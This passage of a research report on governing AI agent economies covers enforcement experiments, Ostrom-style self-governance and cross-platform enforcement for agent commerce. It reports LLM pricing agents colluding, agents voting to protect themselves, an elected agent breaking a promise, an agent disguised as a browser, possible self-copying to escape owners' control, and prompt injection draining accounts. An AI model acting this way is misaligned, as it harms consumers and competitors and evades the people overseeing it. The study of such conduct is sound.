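The number of decision-makers also matters. An agent with a confidential file can follow the rule on its own. In the Cournot market, the outcome depends on both firms, and they have many rounds in which to learn that they profit by not competing with each other. A firm that obeys the ban may also lose money if its competitor retaliates.

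The wording may have contributed to the results. Abdullah X's detailed instruction gave the agent three lawful alternatives: using the inside specialist, asking for approval or having an authorised process remove the sensitive content. The notices in the Cournot market also contained practical advice, whereas the written ban mostly listed what not to do. A ban with better advice might have been more effective, but neither experiment tested this.

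The two kinds of enforcement suit different problems. Abdullah X's guard is designed to block violations before they happen, but it can't easily stop market division, since making 30 units of A is legal by itself. The governance graph relies on sanctions, which would be a poor way to protect a confidential file, because a fine can't undo the disclosure once Beta has read it.

Both experiments are also much simpler than a real economy. The Cournot market has competing firms and a profit motive, but no contracts, new competitors or messages between firms. In Abdullah X's main study, only one model makes decisions, so the result is more useful to a company designing its own workflow than to the operator of an open market. Neither study includes an owner who rewrites an agent's instructions to get around the rules.

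The models are mostly small or inexpensive, and none is among today's most capable. Both teams were also testing their own frameworks. Outsiders could easily repeat at least one of the experiments, since Abdullah X reports that model fees for all 5,280 episodes in his five studies came to about \$3.

### Other tests of warnings and fines

A test in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) helps separate the effect of fines from the effect of information. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Garra scored the results on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The agents scored 0.57 when the prompt warned them not to undermine profitability. Adding a warning about monitoring reduced the score to 0.24, and a financial penalty reduced it to 0.08.

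The agents didn't know how the penalty worked. They saw only that their profits were lower after they had kept prices high, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they recognised a regulator. This supports the view that the fines in the Cournot market had some effect of their own. But Garra ran only seven games for each combination of prompt and rule, and his statistical tests compare different prompts, not the warning with the penalty.

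Changing the firms' own prompt had a larger effect than the penalty. When Garra encouraged the agents to experiment and mentioned that lower prices usually sell more, the score was −0.17 without any regulator. Adding a third seller that set random prices around the competitive level also pushed prices below the competitive benchmark, so adding a competitor may sometimes have more effect than adding a rule.

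Fines don't always work. *Position* (2026), a paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, used a small DeepSeek model both to run the firms and to fine them as a "warden". On a similar scale based on profits, the average fell only from 0.44 to 0.39, well within the margin of error. The warden generally fined firms a few percent of profits, while the governance graph takes at least 35%. A language model may also be less consistent than the Oracle's fixed thresholds.

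Written instructions gave even more varied results. In the *Position* experiments, an instruction to avoid collusion raised the average price from \$1.67 to \$1.90 and reduced the firms' profits. The same paper reports that such instructions worked better with GPT-5.4. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a simple instruction against collusion lowered prices to between \$1.03 and \$1.05, near the cost of production and below the competitive benchmark.

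A market operator can't assume that a one-sentence instruction will have the same effect on every agent, and it may not know which agents have been given one. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* points out that firms may have no reason to add such an instruction and that an enforcer may be unable to verify it. This is probably the best argument for external enforcement in an economy where the agents have many owners. A company can write careful instructions for its own agents, but it can't make its competitors do the same. An operator that sees every company's sales can fine any of them without reading their prompts.

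The operator would still need to know what competition looks like. The researchers could calculate this because they had written the formula for demand, but operators of real markets aren't given one. The operator would also have to act early. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) notes that the Cournot study and similar experiments intervened while collusion was forming. They don't show whether the same rules could break up an established cartel.

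### When enforcement makes things worse

A bad rule can do harm even when it is enforced perfectly. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, tested this by giving the same agents the same task and changing only the penalty for failure. Three agents share 12 units of resources and have three rounds to contribute enough to reach a common target. If they are short after a round, software may remove one of them from the game. Removal might correspond to shutting down a real agent or limiting its access.

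Suppose the agents have 1, 5 and 6 units, and the target is 10. The two richer agents could meet the target together. But if the rule removes the poorest agent after a failed round, they can contribute nothing at first and let that agent be removed.

Chen ran 33,924 games with seven models and 228 combinations of resources and targets. These are the average shares of agents removed for three of the models:

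| Who loses when the group falls short | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the last round, then everyone | 41% | 23% | 0% |
| A random agent | 16% | 40% | 21% |
| An agent chosen by vote | 18% | 76% | 47% |
| The poorest agent | 48% | 71% | 46% |
| The richest agent | 9% | 37% | 58% |

Removing the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most harmful for Claude Haiku 4.5. Changing only the rule shifted each model's average loss by 22 to 58 percentage points. Removing the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule for any model in any of the 228 situations.

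The prompt's wording mattered even when the software enforced the same rule. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, a poorest agent was eliminated 81% of the time when the prompt named the poorest as the one who would lose, but 22% when it didn't. Without that wording, the rate was 65% in three-round games, because the agents could see who had been removed and work out the rule.

Abdullah X found a smaller effect of the same kind in an experiment with shared computing power. Four agents each requested part of a pool of 100 units, and software reduced any request above 30. Agents that needed less than 30 asked for exactly 30 in 2 of 512 decisions when they didn't know the limit. This rose to 23 of 512 when they could see the limit, because they treated it as a suggestion. Adding a sentence that asked them to request only what they needed reduced this to zero. In this case, the enforced rule worked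 best alongside a written instruction.

These games are much simpler than a real market, and Chen doesn't expect the numbers to hold in one. She recommends that operators repeat the test with their own agents and rules, and again whenever either changes. A company that chooses its own models can do this. It is harder in an open market, where owners can replace a model overnight and a penalty that was safe for the old agents may not be safe for the new ones.

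## Should agents or people write the rules?

A badly chosen rule can do harm even when software enforces it perfectly, so it matters who chooses it. In *Artificial Institutions* (2026), the same AI models traded for the same payoffs under different market rules. The rules alone changed the results about as much as large differences between model families did.

Suppose eight delivery firms share a depot with twelve chargers for their electric vans, and each firm has an agent that books charging slots. The firms need rules for who charges when and what happens if a van overstays. They could write them themselves, leave them to the city council or let their agents write them. The people in the flats next door, who hear the vans at night, may want a say too.

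### What Ostrom learned from fisheries and forests

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that many people share. Economists often assumed that the users would ruin such a resource unless an outsider imposed rules on them. Her Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* (Ostrom, 2010), describes many groups that made their own rules and kept the resource going. She identified eight principles that the lasting arrangements tended to share:

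1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more bear more of the cost.
3. Most people affected by the rules can help to make and change them.
4. The monitors are users or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start low and rise if someone keeps breaking the rules.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government accepts the users' right to make their own rules.
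8. If the resource belongs to a larger system, governance has several layers.

A later review covered more than 100 studies that tested these principles. Two-thirds of the studies confirmed that robust arrangements follow most of the principles and failed ones don't.

The third principle bears most directly on who should write the rules. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner tested it in the laboratory in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992). Groups of eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource, which paid less as the group put more into it. A group earned most by putting a total of 36 tokens into the shared resource. In theory, selfish players would put in 64, and groups that couldn't talk put in even more. When players could pay to fine each other, they did it so often that the cost substantially reduced their earnings. But groups that talked first and chose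 to adopt their own system of fines earned 90% of the best possible return.

One weakness of that result is that groups that choose to have fines may be more cooperative to begin with. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, avoided this problem. They had 276 students play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. After ten rounds, groups of four voted on whether to fine anyone who cheated a cooperative partner. The computer then chose at random whether to count the votes. If it ignored them, it also chose at random whether to impose the fine. The researchers could therefore compare people who had voted the same way, some in groups that got the fine by vote and others in groups that got it by chance.

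These are the shares of players who cooperated in the first round with the fine:

| | Group voted for the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| All players | 72% | 50% |
| Players who had voted for it | 82% | 58% |
| Players who had voted against it | 41% | 42% |

After adjusting for the mix of voters, Dal Bó and colleagues calculate that the fine raised cooperation by 50 percentage points when the group chose it and by 36 when the computer did, a difference of about 40%. At first, though, the vote made a difference only to students who had voted for the fine. The 47% who had voted against it also cooperated more in some later rounds, partly because they kept meeting cooperative partners.

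### Would agents respect a rule more if they had made it?

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) sets out several theories of why people obey rules. According to deterrence theory, which underlies deposits and fines, they obey because of the expected penalty, while legitimacy theory says they obey mainly because they accept the authority behind the rule. Deterrence alone doesn't explain the students' behaviour, since the fine was the same size whoever chose it, but legitimacy might.

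It is unclear whether legitimacy affects how a language model behaves. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* notes that earlier work hadn't systematically tested these theories on such models. A vote may not have the same effect on them. If a firm replaces its agent the day after the vote, the new agent will have taken no part in it. Agents may also follow rules without a vote. In the main experiment by Abdullah X, they never broke the detailed instruction, although they had no say in it.

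Agents may also choose worse institutions than people do. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let them choose between a group that could punish free-riders and a group that couldn't. In the human experiment it builds on, people increasingly moved to the group with punishment, even if they had first preferred the other one. According to the summary in *PAVE* (2026), models trained to reason at length consistently chose the group without punishment and exploited it, whereas GPT-4o agents joined the group with punishment and cooperated.

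Ostrom warned that many groups have tried to govern themselves and failed. In her research, selfish behaviour was most common when people didn't know each other and couldn't communicate well. Agents can communicate easily, but in an open market they will often be strangers.

### The case for each side

Even if agents don't respect their own rules more, they might write better ones. They are also faster at it. If a charger fails at two in the morning, the agents could agree on a new queue within seconds, while the firms' managers are asleep.

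Agents may also know more about local conditions. Ostrom's team found 27 kinds of rule about who could use a shared resource and 112 about how they could use it. She tried to work out which specific rules led to success but gave up because the answer varied so much from place to place. An outsider would find it just as hard to write the ideal rules for the depot. The agents know which vans return late and how fast each battery charges, but they don't know how much noise comes through the neighbours' walls.

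Another argument is that no single owner has the right to command everyone else's agents. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) describes buildings where agents from different suppliers act for tenants, owners and operators with conflicting interests. Similarly, none of the eight firms at the depot can give orders to the others, so they have to agree. This is a reason to make rules jointly, but the firms' managers could do that too, and an agent has only the authority its firm gave it.

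The first argument for having people write the rules is legitimacy. A rule that lets vans charge all night affects neighbours who never chose any of the agents. If a councillor wrote that rule, the neighbours could vote the councillor out, which they couldn't do if a booking program wrote it.

People's purposes are also likely to be more stable than their agents'. If a firm switches its agent to another model, the agent may vote differently on the same rule even though the firm's goals have not changed.

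Agents may also write rules that suit agents. For example, they might give an available charger to whichever agent replies first. That makes booking simple for them, but a van with an urgent delivery of medicine may have to wait. Developers can cause this just by rewarding agents for quick bookings, even if no agent wants power.

Törnberg takes a middle position. He wants people to decide what a group of agents is for and which risks are acceptable, and agents to decide how to do the work. In science, for instance, people would set and fund research goals, while agents would come up with hypotheses and try competing approaches. Törnberg has a stake in the idea because he runs MoltJournal, a not-for-profit journal for AI research agents that puts most of his principles into practice. AgentCity divides the work similarly, with people writing its constitution and agents planning the jobs.

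This seems the most sensible of the three positions, but it assumes that people can tell purposes from means. At the depot, the firms and their neighbours might decide how much noise is acceptable at night, and the agents would arrange the queue. But if the agents found that the easiest way to shorten the queue was to ban one of the firms, few people would want to leave that decision to them, even though the ban is only a means.

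### Agents that govern a fishery

A simulation from September 2026 gave agents this kind of choice. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), groups of five agents shared a lake for up to twelve rounds. After each catch, the remaining fish doubled, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needed seven fish a round, and one that ran short and had no savings left counted as starved and was out for good.

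All the agents could talk to each other, but only some groups could make laws. In those groups, agents wrote laws as short programs that could, for example, limit catches, move savings or remove an agent from the group. Software tested each law on a copy of the fishery and showed the voters its immediate effects. A majority could then pass the law.

Rehm used eight models from four providers and ran each model five times in each setting, so there were 40 runs per setting. A run counted as a success if the group lasted all twelve rounds and nobody starved:

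| Fish supply | Successes without laws | Successes with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty for everyone | 21 of 40 (52.5%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Just enough, if the group saves early | 2 of 40 (5%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Eventually enough for only four agents | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

Self-government seemed to help when there was plenty of fish, but even that is uncertain. The gap looks significant by itself (p = 0.035), but not after Rehm corrected for making six comparisons (p = 0.211). With five runs per model, the results are even weaker evidence about any particular model.

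In the worst shortage, four agents could have lived on the lake if the group had removed one early enough. The agents proposed many laws to remove members, but the groups passed only 3.4% of those that named someone. Rehm then tried a version in which one agent could enact laws alone. That agent enacted every such law, and 6 of 40 groups succeeded, compared with 1 of 40 under majority rule.

This is weak evidence for letting one agent rule. The difference of five runs could be due to chance (p = 0.062), and the lone rulers also enacted slightly fewer laws than the majorities, so the two versions differed in more than who decided. Other changes seemed to help more. When Rehm kept the vote but had the agents reason at greater length, 11 groups succeeded, all of them by removing members. When he instead gave the group a reserve of 100 units, 11 groups again succeeded, but ten of these kept all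 five agents. Giving a group a reserve may be better than changing who rules it.

The agents tended to protect themselves. With seven of the eight models, agents were less likely to vote for their own proposal when the preview showed that it would remove them than when it would remove another agent. Qwen 3.5 122B agents approved 85% of their own proposals that would remove another agent and 3% of those that would remove the proposer. But the agents usually refused to remove others as well.

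The agents' votes also depended heavily on how the choice was presented. In a separate test, Rehm showed agents the same law with small changes. They approved it 8% of the time when the preview named the agent that would be removed immediately, but 55% of the time when the removal would come later and the preview showed no effect. Giving them the full code didn't eliminate the difference, although most of them mentioned the removal when they explained their votes. In another test, agents facing the worst shortage accepted their own removal 91% of the time when they were shown a sentence about duty to the community, but only 2.5% of the time when the sentence was about self-interest.

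So whoever writes the ballot may have more influence than the agents that vote. At the depot, that could be the company that supplies the booking software. If people let agents choose the means, they should at least control what a ballot must show and keep some decisions, such as expelling a firm, for themselves.

### Real power or just a title

A vote also matters only if the winner can act. *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, August 2026) ran 24 simulated worlds, each with six agents, for 25 days. The agents ran on GPT or DeepSeek models and used "energy" each day and each time they called their model. An agent that ran out could no longer take part. Agents could earn more energy only by solving cybersecurity puzzles, and only three puzzles were available each day.

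The main comparison used 12 of these worlds. In six, the agents elected one of themselves to decide who got the puzzles. In the other six, they held the same elections, but the winner had only a title, and software handed out the puzzles at random.

Worlds where the winner had real control became more unequal. On Zhang and Shang's scale, which runs from 0 for perfect equality towards 1, average inequality was 0.085 higher in these worlds, mostly because energy was less evenly spread. Elected agents with control also received puzzles more often than those with only a title. But puzzles went unassigned on 2.7 fewer days, and the longest time any agent went without a puzzle was 1.5 days shorter.

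These results rest on only three worlds for each combination of model family and rule. There were 400 ways to divide the worlds between the two rules under this design, and ten of them would have produced a difference at least this large. So the inequality effect is unlikely to be pure chance, but the study gives little evidence of how large it would be in other settings.

Agents also bargained politically when the winner of an election gained real power. In the six worlds where the winner had control, candidates promised puzzles ten times, and agents traded votes for puzzles three times. Neither happened in the worlds where the winner had only a title. In one of the 24 worlds, a candidate promised another agent a puzzle in return for its support, won the election and gave the puzzles to others. It later admitted breaking its promise.

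Whether the elected agents with control did a good job depends on how much equality matters compared with getting the work done. As Törnberg points out, experiments can show whether agents stick to an objective, but not whether the objective is legitimate. People have to decide that, and they need real power to do so. A committee of neighbours at the depot that only received reports about a queue the software had already arranged would be in the same position as the agents with only a title.

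### Which people?

"People should decide" still leaves open which people. In a traditional fishery, the fishers use the lake, own the boats and go hungry if the fish disappear, so it was fairly clear who should take part. At the depot, these roles belong to different groups:

| Group | Why it should have a say | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The eight firms | They pay for the chargers and answer for their agents | They may save money at the neighbours' expense |
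| Their customers | They depend on the deliveries | Most won't spend an evening discussing chargers |
| The city's voters | They can set limits that apply to every depot | Most of them live too far away to care about this one |
| The neighbours | They have to live with the noise | They may block a depot that the rest of the city needs |

Ostrom's third principle gives those affected a say in the rules, and Törnberg also says that the people in charge must answer to them. But the firms needn't consult the neighbours about everything. The firms could decide among themselves how to split the electricity bill, while the neighbours had a vote on noise at night and the city set minimum standards. If the agents alone made the rules, they would represent the firms, perhaps badly, but not the neighbours.

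This approach is harder to use when the people affected are scattered. If shopping agents agreed on a rule that raised the price of school shoes by 1%, millions of parents would each lose a little, and few would hear about the rule. A public authority would probably have to represent them.

In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) make a broader case for public participation. They regard algorithms as institutions because algorithms shape how people deal with each other and who gets what. An AI agent can therefore set rules for others and act under rules itself. They want people to define and record each agent's objectives so that someone can trace responsibility for its actions. They also want people to lead the audits.

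They prefer many separate centres of authority to a single world council. In these centres, the people concerned would take part directly and try out local solutions. Their example is Australia's GovAI platform, which lets public employees develop and test AI tools for their own work. The platform shows how an institution can adapt AI to local needs, but its situation is quite different from a market where rival firms and their neighbours have to agree.

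### Is participation too slow for machines?

One objection is that the depot's agents might rearrange the queue 1,000 times a night, while its neighbours might meet once a month. Almeida and colleagues accept that machines make decisions much faster than people can supervise, and that periodic checks aren't enough. But they warn against relying on ever more software to control the software, because this leaves people with less and less to decide.

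People's slowness in writing rules for agents matters less than it seems, because software can apply the rules quickly once people have agreed on them. Neighbours might spend three months agreeing that no more than four vans may charge after midnight. Software can then check this limit instantly whenever the charging queue changes. Stock exchanges do the same with automatic trading halts.

Ghoroghi proposes two levels of rules for buildings. The higher rules would bind every agent, whoever built it, and would be harder to change than the everyday rules. Software separate from the agents would check each command against a simulation of the building before the command reached any equipment. He accepts that the simulation can be wrong, so someone has to audit it, and people need a way to appeal when the software wrongly blocks a command.

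Slow rule-making is a bigger problem when something unexpected happens. If a power cut leaves only two chargers working, the agents may need a new rule before morning. The firms could let them make a temporary rule that stays within the higher rules and lapses unless people renew it at their next meeting. This works only if temporary rules are rare, because people with 90 of them to consider at a monthly meeting would probably approve most without much thought.

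People might also be too quick to accept a rule that harms someone later. Rehm's agents approved a delayed removal far more often than an immediate one, even though most had noticed what the law would do. If the depot's agents also wrote their rules as programs, the firms could test each rule on a simulated power cut before the meeting. The neighbours and managers could then see how many vans would charge after midnight and which firm would lose its place.

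## Can the checks be enforced across many separate systems?

The eight firms at the depot share one building, so they can agree on rules and watch each other follow them. Agents that meet online often have no such shared setting. Suppose Maya, in Chicago, tells her shopping agent to buy a new telescope for at most \$400. The agent finds one for \$380 on an online marketplace, from a shop in another country. It asks the shop's agent whether the telescope is new. The shop's agent says yes, and Maya's agent pays by card. A week later, a refurbished telescope arrives with a scratched mirror.

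### One telescope, four systems

The purchase passed through four systems with different owners, and each owner can do only part of what Maya needs:

| System | What its owner can see | What it can prove | What it can stop | How it can compensate Maya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's agent | Her instruction and the shop's answer | What the two agents wrote | The payment, before it leaves | Only if the agent's provider has promised to |
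| Marketplace | The listing, messages on its site and other buyers' complaints | What the shop offered | The listing and the shop's payout | From money it still holds |
| Card network and banks | The amount, the shop and the time | That someone paid | A payment that breaks their rules | By taking the money back from the shop's bank |
| Shop's agent | The shop's stock records | Where the telescope came from | The sale | If the shop agrees or a court can force it |

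The shop has the best evidence but the least reason to share it. The banks can return the money but know little about the deal. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that six large banks, including Bank of America and ING, complained in September that dispute procedures leave out some of the parties involved.

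If both agents sign their messages, Maya can prove that the shop's agent answered yes. She still has to show that the telescope isn't new, and a photograph of the mirror will help her more than any log. The easiest remedy is for the marketplace to hold the \$380 until she opens the box. Nobody then has to pursue a shop abroad, but the marketplace has to decide whether she is telling the truth.

### Where could anyone enforce a rule?

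Each of these organisations could set conditions for agents, and so could model developers, cloud providers and governments. All of them have gaps:

| Who or what applies the rule | What it can block | What passes around it |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Harmful requests, and customers who misuse its model | Open-weight models on other people's computers |
| Cloud provider | Any program on its machines | Agents on private computers or foreign clouds |
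| Marketplace | Listings, payouts and agents it recognises | Agents that pass for ordinary customers, and direct sales |
| Payment network | Payments, and agents that haven't registered | Stablecoins, and agents that use a customer's password |
| Shared ledger | Transactions that break a smart contract | Everything that happens off that ledger |
| State | People, companies and property within its reach | Anonymous operators and sellers abroad |

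A developer that runs its model on its own servers can suspend a shop that uses it to cheat. But some developers publish open-weight models, and Hadfield and Koh note that anyone can download and modify these. If the shop runs one, the developer can't monitor how the model is used or withdraw it. Even a carefully trained model may repeat a lie without recognising it, for example if the shop has falsely listed the telescope as new in its stock records.

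A cloud provider can stop an agent regardless of which model the agent uses. Blycha and colleagues describe a platform that the chip company NVIDIA announced in September 2026. It confines each agent to an isolated environment and uses separate hardware to quarantine any agent that tries to leave. This helps a company contain its own agents, but a dishonest shop won't install it. Blycha and colleagues also cite an Anthropic article from October, which suggests that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. If so, control over data centres would not be enough to stop every agent that escapes its owner's control.

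Marketplaces are better placed to enforce checks because they deal with both sides of a sale, but they have to recognise an agent before they can exclude it. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser can log in to a shopper's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon said that Perplexity had disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. A judge temporarily barred the agent in March 2026. An appeals court overturned the ban in August, reasoning that Perplexity's users, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. The court left that ruling in place in September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

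The ruling makes it harder for a US marketplace to use anti-hacking law against the maker of an agent, but it doesn't require Amazon to let agents in. The lawsuit continues, and Amazon can still try to detect and block agents.

Banks have the same difficulty when an agent logs in with a customer's password. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* describes how four US financial firms responded in October. JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said they block outside agents that log in this way, although customers can still share some account data through approved connections. Wells Fargo lets customers use agents at their own risk. Schwab's chief executive said the firm blocks attempts by unauthorised agents to move clients' money, and does so 10 to 20 times a week.

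Card networks have instead begun to allow agents under certain conditions. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* reports that Visa requires companies offering agent payments to register, verify each user's instruction, enforce its limits and keep records. These requirements would close much of the gap between what the bank sees and what Maya authorised, but they wouldn't reveal that the mirror was scratched.

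Marketplaces and payment networks seem the best places to enforce rules about trade, because money passes through them whichever model an agent uses. They can do much less about harm that involves no purchase, such as the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

### What does a seller gain by joining?

Rules at these points create a regulated zone, a set of markets and payment services that admit only agents that meet certain conditions. The telescope shop can join the zone or sell elsewhere. Suppose, in thousands of dollars a month, that compliance would cost it 5 and that access to the zone's customers is worth 8:

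join: 8 − 5 = 3

stay out, with nowhere else to sell: 0

The shop joins the regulated zone. Then someone opens an unregulated market where the shop can earn 4 with no compliance costs. If the shop has to choose between them, it leaves the zone, where it earns only 3 after compliance costs. The zone still offers twice as much business, but the extra business is worth less than the cost of following the zone's rules.

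The shop might be able to earn 3 + 4 = 7 by sending one agent to the regulated zone and another to the unregulated market. It would then behave well in the zone and keep its worst conduct outside. If the zone bans members from trading outside, the shop must choose between 3 and 4, and it leaves. The ban is also hard to enforce unless the zone can link both agents to the same owner.

Three policies could change the shop's decision. The numbers are again only illustrations:

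| Change | Regulated zone | Unregulated market | Shop's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 − 5 = 3 | 4 | Leave |
| A second zone, worth 3, recognises the same certificate | 8 + 3 − 5 = 6 | 4 | Join |
| Insurance costs 1 but brings in extra business worth 3 | 8 + 3 − 5 − 1 = 5 | 4 | Join |
| Three of ten large buyers stop dealing with unidentified agents | 8 − 5 = 3 | 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 | Join |

Mutual recognition means zones accept each other's checks. Without it, the shop would have to spend another 5 to reach customers worth only 3, so it wouldn't try to reach them. But recognition also lets the shop pick the easiest certifier. If the second zone issues certificates for 2, the shop can get one there and earn 8 + 3 − 2 = 9, and the first zone's stricter rules no longer bind it. Zones that recognise each other therefore need a common minimum standard and some way to check that both apply it.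 Tomašev and colleagues want international standards so that badly behaved agents have no safe haven, and they accept that verification may be necessary.

Insurance can make the zone more attractive to buyers. Only 24% of consumers in a PYMNTS survey were willing to let an agent both shop and pay, so protection against mistakes might bring in many more. American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce*. That gives an agent's provider a reason to register even where no law requires it. An insurer can also refuse to cover agents without proper controls, and insurance then becomes a condition of entry. If the extra business were worth only 2, though, the shop would earn 4 in either market.

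Refusing to deal with unidentified agents makes the unregulated market less valuable. Hadfield and Koh point out that merchants formed clubs to enforce good behaviour long before governments regulated trade. Members kept records of each other's conduct and could exclude a cheat. In the telescope example, ten large buyers each account for a tenth of the 4 that the shop can earn in the unregulated market. If two of them refuse to deal there, the shop can still earn 3.2, so it stays outside the regulated market. A third refusal brings it in. Each buyer would prefer that others give up the cheap supplies, so a law or an agreement may be needed to get enough of them to refuse.

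The unregulated alternative may not yet be worth much to most sellers. Catalini, Crowley and colleagues estimate in *Agents are starting to operate real systems* that x402 handles about \$1.6 million a month in agent payments, after removing artificial activity such as people trading with themselves. Bloomberg had reported \$24 million. Many x402 users obey the law, so it isn't the same as an unregulated market, but its small size suggests that a shop with ordinary customers can't yet give up cards. Regulators may find it easier to attract agents now than after a large unregulated market has formed.

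### Should the rules belong to a ledger or a gatekeeper?

All these policies work by excluding someone, so a great deal depends on who controls access. Supporters of shared ledgers don't want a single company to have that control. Catalini and colleagues wrote their article for a16z crypto, which invests in blockchain companies and so has money at stake. They argue that a community's votes mean little if one company supplies the AI that carries out the decisions and can change it with an update. On a shared ledger, people can check what an agent did, and the agent can take its identity and record to another platform.

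They also argue that sellers can use ledgers even if card companies would struggle to assess them. A program that sells web searches for a fraction of a cent may have no website or legal entity, but its developer can accept stablecoin payments without an agreement with a card processor. Gong expects agents to spread first in decentralised finance, where software can already trade on a public ledger without opening a conventional account. Ordinary finance requires identity checks, permissions and someone to accept liability.

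People who prefer gatekeepers can reply that the checks that keep out a useful program also keep out a thief, and that a ledger cannot compel anyone to do anything off the ledger. A smart contract could hold Maya's \$380 and refund it if the telescope turns out to be refurbished, even if the shop were in a country whose courts ignored her. But somebody would have to inspect the telescope and submit the result to the contract. If the mirror later fell out and injured her, she couldn't recover more through the contract than the shop had deposited.

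The argument for ledgers is the stronger one when the goods are digital and a program can check them, for example by comparing a file with its fingerprint. People have to inspect telescopes and most other physical goods anyway, so a marketplace with a returns department may work better for those. Gong similarly thinks ledgers can solve particular coordination problems in finance but shouldn't become the basis of everything.

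Critics of both fear that a few companies will decide who may trade. Gatekeepers often have commercial reasons to keep agents out. A typical US current account pays about 0.1% interest, or \$10 a year on \$10,000. An agent could move that money to an account that pays 3.3%, where it would earn \$330. National Law Review cites an estimate that such transfers could cost banks \$47 billion a year. The banks' security concerns may be sincere, but blocking agents also protects their cheapest source of money. Similarly, Perplexity claims that Amazon objects to its agent because agents don't look at advertisements.

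Opening these systems to AI agents would give power to someone else. In National Law Review's *The End of Shopping*, law professor Mark Bartholomew warns that the company behind a shopping agent could decide which products consumers see, and might favour sellers that pay it. Companies can also have power over assets on ledgers. For example, Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, can freeze coins held at a particular address. Tomašev and colleagues add that powerful people, or a group of agents, might take control of the bodies that enforce the rules and use them against others.

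A reasonable compromise would be to let gatekeepers set security conditions but require them to publish those conditions, apply them to their own agents and give reasons for any refusal that an outsider can review. A US dispute over bank data may show whether this is feasible, although it concerns access to data rather than an agent's power to move money. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, adopted a rule that would make banks share account data with third parties authorised by the customer. A court blocked its enforcement, and the regulator is now rewriting it. The open questions include who can act as a customer's representative and whether banks may charge for access.

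A controlled connection would also address part of the banks' security argument. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports that the Bank Policy Institute, a banking lobby group, warned in a blog post that someone could empty a customer's account by planting malicious instructions for the customer's agent. A separate credential with a spending limit, like the one the theatre gave its agent, would cap that loss.

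### Evidence that reveals too much

Whoever controls access needs evidence, and good evidence is often private. To settle Maya's complaint, an arbiter may need to see her instruction to the agent. But if the shop had seen that instruction before the sale, it would have known she was willing to pay \$400 and might have raised its price. Other instructions reveal more sensitive facts, such as a customer's illness or her plan to leave her husband.

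A ledger could store a fingerprint of the instruction instead of the text, but a seller may still be able to work out the text. If everything but Maya's spending limit is predictable and the limit is a whole number of dollars up to \$10,000, the seller needs at most 10,000 guesses to find the matching fingerprint, which a computer can make almost instantly. Adding a long random number to the text before taking its fingerprint prevents this, as long as Maya's agent keeps the number secret until there is a dispute.

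Cryptography can do better for simple facts. Maya's agent could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a price was within her limit without revealing the limit. But no such proof can establish that a telescope is new. The arbiter has to read the messages and look at the photographs to decide that, so the practical safeguard is to release them only to the arbiter, for a real dispute and for a set time.

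Looking for patterns across marketplaces conflicts more sharply with privacy. Selling one refurbished telescope as new might be an honest mistake, but selling 300 across five marketplaces is probably fraud. To find the pattern, the marketplaces have to combine their records, which would also reveal what millions of innocent people bought. They could instead share only the number of complaints about each seller. That would expose a shop that cheats under one name, but not one that uses a different name on every marketplace. To connect those names, someone needs to know who owns each agent.

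A permanent public ledger makes this worse because people sometimes have a legal right to have their data erased. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation grants that right in many circumstances. Keeping personal details off the ledger is safer, though outsiders can then check less for themselves.

### What can the buyer get back?

Payment law already covers part of Maya's problem, so she doesn't have to wait for new institutions. Her rights depend on how she paid and what went wrong.

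Paying by credit card gives Maya a good chance of reversing the charge for the scratched telescope. The US Truth in Lending Act lets cardholders dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. She normally has 60 days from the first statement that shows the charge. The shop may reply that she accepted the telescope and is only complaining about its quality, which this procedure doesn't cover, so she should object as soon as she opens the box.

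Suppose instead that the telescope was new but her agent ignored the \$400 limit and paid \$600. US law may treat this payment as authorised, even though most people would not. Regulation E, which covers debit cards and bank transfers, excludes payments by a person to whom the consumer gave the means of access, unless she has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. Mondaq concludes that a transfer by an agent with the customer's credentials therefore counts as authorised even if the agent exceeded its instructions. For credit cards, the test is whether the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, which may lead to the same result.

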